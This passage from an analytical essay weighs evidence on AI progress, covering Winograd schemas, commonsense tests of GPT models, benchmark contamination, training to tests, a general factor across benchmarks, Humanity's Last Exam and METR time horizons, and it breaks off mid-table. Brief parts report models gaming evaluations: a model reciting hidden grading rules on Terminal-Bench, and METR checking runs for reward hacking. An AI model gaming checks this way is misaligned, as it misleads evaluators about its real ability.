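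He also said in advance that he would consider the methods more general if they learned Go purely by self-play or achieved superhuman results in other games. DeepMind had done both by the end of 2017. Its program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In January 2017, the best deep-learning chess program in Constantin's survey had been about as strong as an ordinary program of the late 1990s. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess couldn't play Go.

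The critics of 2017 look better when judged by Brundage's distinction between systems and methods than when judged by a list of tasks. They were largely right that every system was narrow, but had less support if they concluded that the methods were narrow too.

### The test of common sense

Language was the hardest case for deep learning in 2017, and researchers already had a test for it. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. Readers rely on what they know about objects and containers, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas,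 after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, taken mostly from published writing, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the examples published beforehand, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

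Three years later, the challenge was largely solved. The best accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

Some of the sentences were easier than their writers had intended. In 37 of the 273, word associations alone give the answer. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing fallen trees. But even if the November system got all 37 right, it must have solved about 89% of the rest. Other flaws may have mattered more. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly after researchers corrected for lax scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and overlap with training text.

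In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find "clever tricks" for Winograd schemas and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concede that he and other early doubters were right, and that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense.

Hofstadter was right about what success would prove, but not quite right about how systems would achieve it. The winning systems were language models that first learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and then got some extra training on pronoun problems, rather than mainly collections of tricks for pronouns.

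### One model for many tasks

A model has to learn a great deal about what a text describes to predict its next word well. Predicting the word after "The French for cheese is" requires some French, and completing a sum requires some arithmetic. Text from the internet includes translations, quizzes, summaries and computer programs, so a model that learns to predict it gets practice at many tasks that nobody chose for it.

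Developers exploited this in two steps. From 2018 they trained one large model on text, then trained a copy of it a little further for each task, as image researchers already did with ImageNet networks. This fine-tuning saved most of the work of building a new system, but each task still needed its own specialised copy. The second step was to leave the model unchanged and describe the task in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this approach famous in 2020. A user could write a few questions with answers, add a new question, and GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern.

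Scores from those years show both steps. GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averages results on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In October 2018, Google's model BERT raised the best average from 72.8 to 80.5, while people scored 87.1. On one of the nine tasks, which used Winograd schemas, systems built on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. By June 2019, another fine-tuned model had reached 89.0% on that task.

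Systems had by then passed the human average on GLUE, and researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE. The first systems scored about 71 on it, compared with 89.8 for people, and in January 2021 a Microsoft model scored 90.3. Those systems were fine-tuned for its tasks, while GPT-3 scored about 72 from examples in the prompt alone, slightly better than a fine-tuned version of BERT. GPT-3 also got nearly 90% of Winograd schemas right without any training on pronoun problems, though some of the sentences had appeared in its training text.

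GPT-3 was a general system in Brundage's sense, though a weak one, because the same network translated, answered questions and did simple arithmetic. Critics could no longer say that each new ability needed a new system. The question became how well one system could handle problems unlike those in the benchmarks.

GPT-3 did badly at continuing short everyday scenes written by Davis and Marcus. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) compares two versions of the model. The version tested in 2020 succeeded in 45% of 157 tests, and the one tested in 2022 succeeded in 50% of 80. In one prompt, a meeting started at 3:30 and a train left at 4:30. GPT-3 had the traveller reach the station in time even when the story said that the meeting had lasted over an hour. Another prompt asked how many frogs were left on a log after two of six had gone and three had joined.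 The older version answered correctly, but the newer one didn't.

Davis and Marcus chose prompts to expose weaknesses and marked strictly. They failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork, though the rest was fine. So the 50% failure rate doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use, but it does show that the Winograd result had settled little. In the same month that GPT-3 failed half of his other tests, Davis was confident it would do well on Winograd schemas, as he mentions in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022).

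### The evidence that would have changed Davis's mind

Unlike most critics, Davis said beforehand what would prove him wrong, in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI (*Conversation with Ernie Davis*, 2019). He said he would be impressed by a system that answered all the questions in a set he had designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, or by a program that could read basic stories or watch a film and answer questions about them. He would be surprised to see human-level AI "across the board" within fifty years, but "startling progress" in understanding would shorten that forecast.

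Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, gives fifty sample questions, such as whether you can fold a watermelon, whether you can see your hand if you hold it behind your head, and how soon the earth will set if you are standing on the moon with the earth directly overhead (it never will). School exams leave out such questions because every pupil knows the answers or can work them out, and Davis reasoned that the internet would mostly leave them out too. He felt sure that at most a few of the fifty would be easy for the programs of 2015.

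Nobody seems to have published a current model's results on the full set. A perfect score would be hard to interpret anyway, because the questions have been online for over a decade. Davis kept writing new problems of the same kind, which make a better test.

One question in the 2015 set is whether it is safe to drink milk with a little bleach in it if you avoid swallowing the bleach. Seven years later, GPT-3 handled a similar scene with bleach in cranberry juice. Another question is where a child was born if the mother was in Los Angeles and the father in Boston. GPT-3 failed a version with the mother in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo, accepting that the child had been born in an aeroplane. It also failed when asked what an astronaut on the moon sees during a solar eclipse on earth.

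For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) put together 105 original science and mathematics problems, most of which needed only school or first-year university science. The better of their two set-ups, GPT-4 able to run computer code, solved 53 completely. Thirteen months later OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) credits it with 90. That count is slightly generous, because he assumed nine of the correct answers after seeing the model solve three similar problems, and his notes describe mistakes in three others that he counted as right. He compared the model to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

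Most of the remaining mistakes involved spatial reasoning. The model now gave the right answers for an astronaut on the near side of the moon, but it gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the earth.

The newest evidence of this kind, from March 2026, is *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 questions written to be trivially easy for people and grouped by the kind of mistake they invite. One asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Models that recommend walking account for the short distance but not for the need to bring the car. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%, and answered 74% of the questions correctly every time. The extra reasoning added only about three points. On questions that, like the rental car one, involve an object that has to be brought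 along, the eight models averaged 40%. Two older models scored zero on these, so the other six averaged about 53%.

Tang's figures are rougher than they look. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model works out to three. Another AI model marked the answers. No group of people took the test, and people disagree more than one might expect about what is obvious. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time, which may mean that the models share a weakness or that the questions are faulty. Tang also picked trick questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the score overstates how often models make mistakes in general.

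Leading models in early 2026 did not meet Davis's condition of answering every question of this kind. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad, while researchers kept finding simple problems, such as counting the letters in a word, that the most advanced models got wrong. Davis's 2015 prediction that AI programs would be capable of "superhuman calculations at one minute, and subhuman confusions at the next" has held up better than most forecasts from the period.

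**Stories and films.** Davis's condition here was easier to meet, since he asked only for "basic narrative text" and gave no pass mark. GPT-3 was erratic on scenes a few sentences long. By 2025 people routinely gave chatbots whole chapters and asked about the characters' motives, so on a plain reading the condition for stories has been met. Film is less clear. In May 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of up to an hour. No system could have come near that in 2019. But picking one of four answers about a video is easier than explaining why a character in a two-hour film lied, and the visual lapses that BabyVision found in early 2026 would matter for some scenes.

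Davis's fifty-year forecast runs to 2069, so no one can confirm it yet. His reasons are easier to check. He said that researchers didn't know how to give computers common sense or how to represent the meaning of language and images, and that they had no good theory of learning. He thought deep learning was unlikely to solve these problems without "a major turnaround", and that the work would take decades even after that.

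No such turnaround happened. Developers stayed with deep learning, made the models much larger and added new kinds of training. The models improved enormously on Davis's own problems, though nobody produced the theories he thought necessary. This undermines his main reason for expecting slow progress, but it doesn't refute the forecast itself, because a single lasting weakness would keep AI from reaching human level "across the board." In January 2025 he and Marcus were still arguing that chatbots lacked common sense, according to Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots*.

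How long the forecast holds therefore depends on how quickly such weaknesses disappear. Tang chose questions that were hard for models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got 60% of them wrong, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, got 29% wrong. The error rate halved in about two years, roughly the pace of improvement in the ImageNet contest.

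## Do rising scores show a general improvement, or only better scores?

Newer models can score higher on tests like Tang's because they are more able, because their developers trained them on the test questions, or because their developers prepared them for that kind of test. Some developers publish only their best results, and a test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. These effects are harder to rule out than they were for ImageNet, where researchers could collect new photographs and run every published network on them. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which contains many of the tests.

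### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) described a direct way to detect it in base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally invents more questions in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the real test, often in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original's typo, "examble".

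Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They tested four models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions that leaked on four of the benchmarks, and each model's average score on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
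| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, a model from Baidu, falls from first place to last. But the bottom row is a worst case, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question if it had never seen it. On GSM8K, this assumption cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. Only 20% of the GSM8K questions had not leaked, so ERNIE must have got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. This suggests that the leak added about 5 points to its overall score, rather than 74. The real benefit may be larger, since the model could have seen questions that it didn't recite.

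An experiment can properly measure the benefit of having seen the answers if the researcher controls what the model has seen. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new tasks, each a database query or short Python program with one value missing and four candidates to fill the gap. Singh chose the correct value arbitrarily, so skill doesn't help a model that hasn't seen the answer. Singh then trained two copies of each of two language models, showing each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that one copy had seen the answer to any given task and the other hadn't.

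The copies that had not seen an answer got about 25% right, the rate expected from guessing. The copies that had seen it did better by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost as large on reworded tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the database or program. Rewording questions is therefore an imperfect check for contamination. The gains are fairly small given that each copy saw each answer 64 times, but the only thing to learn from each of Singh's tasks was an arbitrary fact, whereas a leaked solution to a mathematics problem can also teach a method.

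*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three full copies of six real mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%, so contamination took far less training but raised scores less on average.

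### Training for the test

Developers can raise a model's score without training it on the test questions. They can train it on thousands of similar questions, or teach it the answer format and whatever the grader rewards. Schools do much the same with past exam papers, and pupils do learn from them. How much real progress such practice produces depends on how far the improvement carries over to other tasks.

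Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. As that share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on the other tests they tried.

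Qin and colleagues looked for the same effect in programming. They used 89 tasks in which Gavin and Justin Lo had slightly changed the requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase file names. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign that developers had fitted the models to the original benchmark. The changed tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. Kimi still led DeepSeek on the changed tasks, though by 5.5 points instead of 8.0.

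They found a more specific sign on Terminal-Bench, where a program checks each solution against rules that the model can't see. One task calls for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the range of notes allowed for each voice, which appeared only in the hidden rules. That match alone could be a good guess, since music textbooks give standard ranges for choirs. But the model also stated hidden rules while working normally on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only one. (An AI judge did the counting, so the figures are approximate.)

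### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena uses votes to give models ratings much like those in chess. In early 2025, it let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much a company could gain by picking the best of several versions. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the difference was luck. With that much error, the best of 27 identical models would on average appear about 20 points better than it really was. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of comparisons, but it can move a model past several rivals. A company can gain more by choosing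 among versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they say so in the paper, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. Selective reporting matters most for comparisons between companies. It would add to the trend from year to year only if companies kept increasing the number of versions they tried, or got better at choosing among them.

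### Tests that cover less than their names suggest

A model can score well on a test that its developers have never seen and still lack the ability the test is named for. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but it has rooms for particular categories, such as carrots and tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

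Raji and colleagues examine ImageNet and GLUE, whose creators presented them as measures of general object recognition and general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that the tasks in a general test would have been chosen systematically or from a theory of vision or language, but the creators seem to have used whatever was easily available. Shared tests had worked well in speech recognition and translation from the 1980s because researchers could compare the test with a specific job. No single job corresponds to "understanding language", so Raji and colleagues conclude that no fixed dataset can measure it.

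A test can be a poor sample of the ability it is meant to measure. A model could answer many of MMMU's questions about images without seeing the images, and solving Winograd schemas did not show common sense. But scores on such a test can still predict performance elsewhere. Networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on ObjectNet too. Researchers can measure how well a score predicts performance on other tasks by giving the same models many different tests.

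### Scores on different tests rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed the pattern to a single factor, which he called general intelligence, or g. Several groups have since looked for a similar factor in language models.

The usual method is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component accounts for as much as possible of what remains. If ten tests measured ten unrelated abilities equally well, the first component would account for only about a tenth of the variation.

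Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and languages other than English. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores between models. The second emphasised mathematics and code, the third mostly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97%. Among models of different sizes built in the same way, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

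They also used these components to predict performance on tests outside the original set. Using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in a computer environment. This is better evidence of generality than the 80% figure, because the agent tasks differ from most of the original benchmarks, which are sets of short questions.

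Late in 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same method to newer models and a more varied set of tests, including computer use, games and video. The first component explained about half the variation in scores and again gave positive weight to every test listed. The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

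The share fell from 80% to about half, probably because the newer benchmarks were more varied, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Most models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models. Epoch AI also made a simpler comparison, using only pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median correlation between how two benchmarks ranked the models was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

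Small differences in rank mean little, however. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warned that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one factor explains much of the difference between models, a single number for each model can summarise many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

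score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI explains that when the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark soon stops distinguishing between the best models.

Suppose two models take an easy test and a hard one.

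| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1.8% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

In the formula, the natural log-odds of a score equal a(C − D). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, which is log-odds of 0, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88%, which is log-odds of about 2, so its capability is 2. Model B scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must equal Model B's capability of 2. Model A scores 1.8% on the hard test, which is log-odds of −4, and since −4 = a(0 − 2), the hard test's slope is 2.

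Suppose a third model takes only the hard test and gets 88%. Its log-odds are 2, so 2 = 2(C − 2) and its capability is 3. It should therefore score σ(3), or 95%, on the easy test, where Model A scored 50%. Such comparisons let Epoch AI rank models released years apart, as long as enough models in between have taken both old and new tests. The one-unit gain in capability from Model B to the third model adds 7 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

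The original study had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale.

In the small example, four scores determine four unknown numbers, so the formula fits perfectly whether or not the models have anything like a general capability. The real data has about five scores for every unknown, so the formula could fail to fit. If a higher capability always means a higher expected score, every benchmark should rank the models in the same order, apart from noise. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. It was less accurate in some cases. For example, Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse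 on a test involving images.

The capability numbers also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining tests therefore seems to average out some of their individual quirks.

The method also partly protects against contamination. If a developer trains a model on one leaked test, the model's score on that test will stand out from its other scores. But if the developer prepares the model for most of the 41 tests, the model's capability number will rise, and the method won't show why.

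### Does a common factor mean general ability?

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age. Something similar could be true of AI models. The samples include weak models from several years ago and strong recent ones, so any two tests with rising scores will be correlated, even if developers improved the two abilities separately.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this explanation on 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component still explained 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. A model that was much better at mathematics than its release date predicted was usually better at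 programming too. Nineteen models is a small sample, but the result agrees with the larger studies. Release dates alone don't seem to explain the common factor.

The pattern may have weakened since. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that models are starting to specialise, but admits that four models are too few to establish this. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

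Even a lasting common factor wouldn't show what produced it. Epoch AI describes a "deep" case, in which one underlying ability affects performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves everything. It also describes a "contingent" case, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Test scores would look much the same in either case.

The results so far partly support both explanations. When Ruan and colleagues compared models built in the same way, extra compute raised scores across benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics, and developers pay for specialised training data in many fields. Epoch AI treats both facts as evidence for the contingent case, though not strong evidence. The difference may not matter much to someone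 using a model, but it matters to a forecaster, because in the contingent case developers have to pay for progress on each new kind of task, and abilities that nobody works on may not improve.

The choice of tests also limits these studies, because a component analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests measures. Benchmark makers prefer questions with short, definite answers because a program can mark thousands of them cheaply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Any differences in how well models can run a six-month project or judge whether a customer is telling the truth are mostly missing from the data. The wide gaps between leading models on BabyVision show how much an unusual test can change the comparison.

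Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual and uncontaminated benchmark follow the common factor. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. There is also a bias in the other direction, because benchmarks on which the leading models do badly tend to attract attention.

### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the leading models had nearly reached the highest possible score on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A benchmark in this state is saturated, meaning the best systems all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

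Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to replace it with *Humanity's Last Exam*, intended to be the hardest test of its kind. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, offering prizes of up to $5,000. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. The final 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short exact answers.

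Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected questions the models answered correctly. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained for human experts to review. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished test, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Lee puts the best score in April 2026 at 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

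Phan and colleagues point out that the starting scores were artificially low. For example, two equally good models might each be able to answer 30% of the candidate questions, with no correlation between which ones they can answer. If the organisers remove every question the first model can answer, it scores 0% on the rest, but the second still scores 30%. A model released after the test can therefore look better than its predecessors just because it fails on different questions. This can explain only part of the first rise in scores, and none of the later rise from 44.7% to 74.2%.

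Tools account for some of the difference, because the early scores come from models answering without them. Contamination may account for some too, since the questions have been public since early 2025 and could have entered training data, and a model that can search the web might find discussions of the answers. The organisers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, and *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5. This outside test points to a large real improvement, although it can't rule out contamination.

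The size of the improvement in ability is harder to determine. The rise from 8% to 74.2% is a gain of 3.5 in natural log-odds. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, this gain equals the test's slope multiplied by the gain in capability. If the slope were 1, capability would have risen by 3.5 units, more than three times the difference between the original GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). If the slope were 5, it would have risen by 0.7 units, about two thirds of that difference. A fast rise on one test could therefore come from a large gain in capability, or from a smaller gain on a test whose questions are all about equally hard. Scores on other tests are needed to tell which.

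The exam's breadth is evidence against the claim that progress is narrow. No human specialist could answer most questions in all three of hummingbird anatomy, Biblical Hebrew and graph theory, and one model now answers about three quarters of the exam's questions correctly. But every question is self-contained and has a known answer. When they introduced the exam, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions of this kind, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Anthropic reported that the same model scored 41.3% on a benchmark of paid freelance projects.

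Phan and colleagues also withheld a private set of questions to detect models fitted to the public ones. If a model scored 74% on the public questions and much less on equally hard private ones, the difference would measure how much of its public score came from exposure to those questions.

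## Is the length of task that AI can complete growing exponentially?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has no upper limit, unlike a score on Humanity's Last Exam, which cannot exceed 100%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, partly because benchmark scores revealed so little about real work. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. They often seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

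METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is probably now the best-known evidence for exponential progress in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the benchmark many people's introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for predicting when very capable AI will arrive.

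### From timed engineers to a trend line

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. To time each task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

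METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people timed to measure a task's length start with no background knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

Each model then attempts every task six times, using software tools. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checking program without really doing the task. For each model, METR fits a success curve:

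p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The number β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then perform as follows.

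| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 10 | 9% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap was a little wider for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 instead of 4. That corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

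Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon h against the model's release date d and fits a straight line, log h = a + b·d. A straight line on this chart means the horizon is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b.

If β stays at 1, each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task. The logarithm of the horizon therefore behaves like a chess rating, and an exponential rise in the horizon is equivalent to a linear rise in log-odds. The success rate on any single task still follows an S-curve. For an eight-hour task, models with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours would succeed 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% of the time.

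The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

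A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if a model's chances depended only on how long the task takes people, so something besides length clearly affects which tasks a model can do.

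### Doubling every seven months, or every four?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

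METR revised its task collection in January 2026. The new collection, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table compares doubling times on the old and new collections.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
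| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the three oldest models, so the revised figure since 2019 still relies on their old results.

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

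The choice of tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time also shortens on the original tasks, from 196 to 109 days. In August 2025, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave similar doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

A series whose doubling time keeps getting shorter is growing faster than exponentially. The data could also fit two exponentials, with a break in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. METR's revised trend since 2023 uses only 11 leading models, too few to choose between these descriptions with confidence. Picking 2024 as the starting point after seeing that progress was fast that year is also risky. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR suggested a speed-up in its first report, but only six models supported it.

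### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so few tasks are longer than their horizons. The table shows several models' results on the revised tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
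|---|---|---|---|
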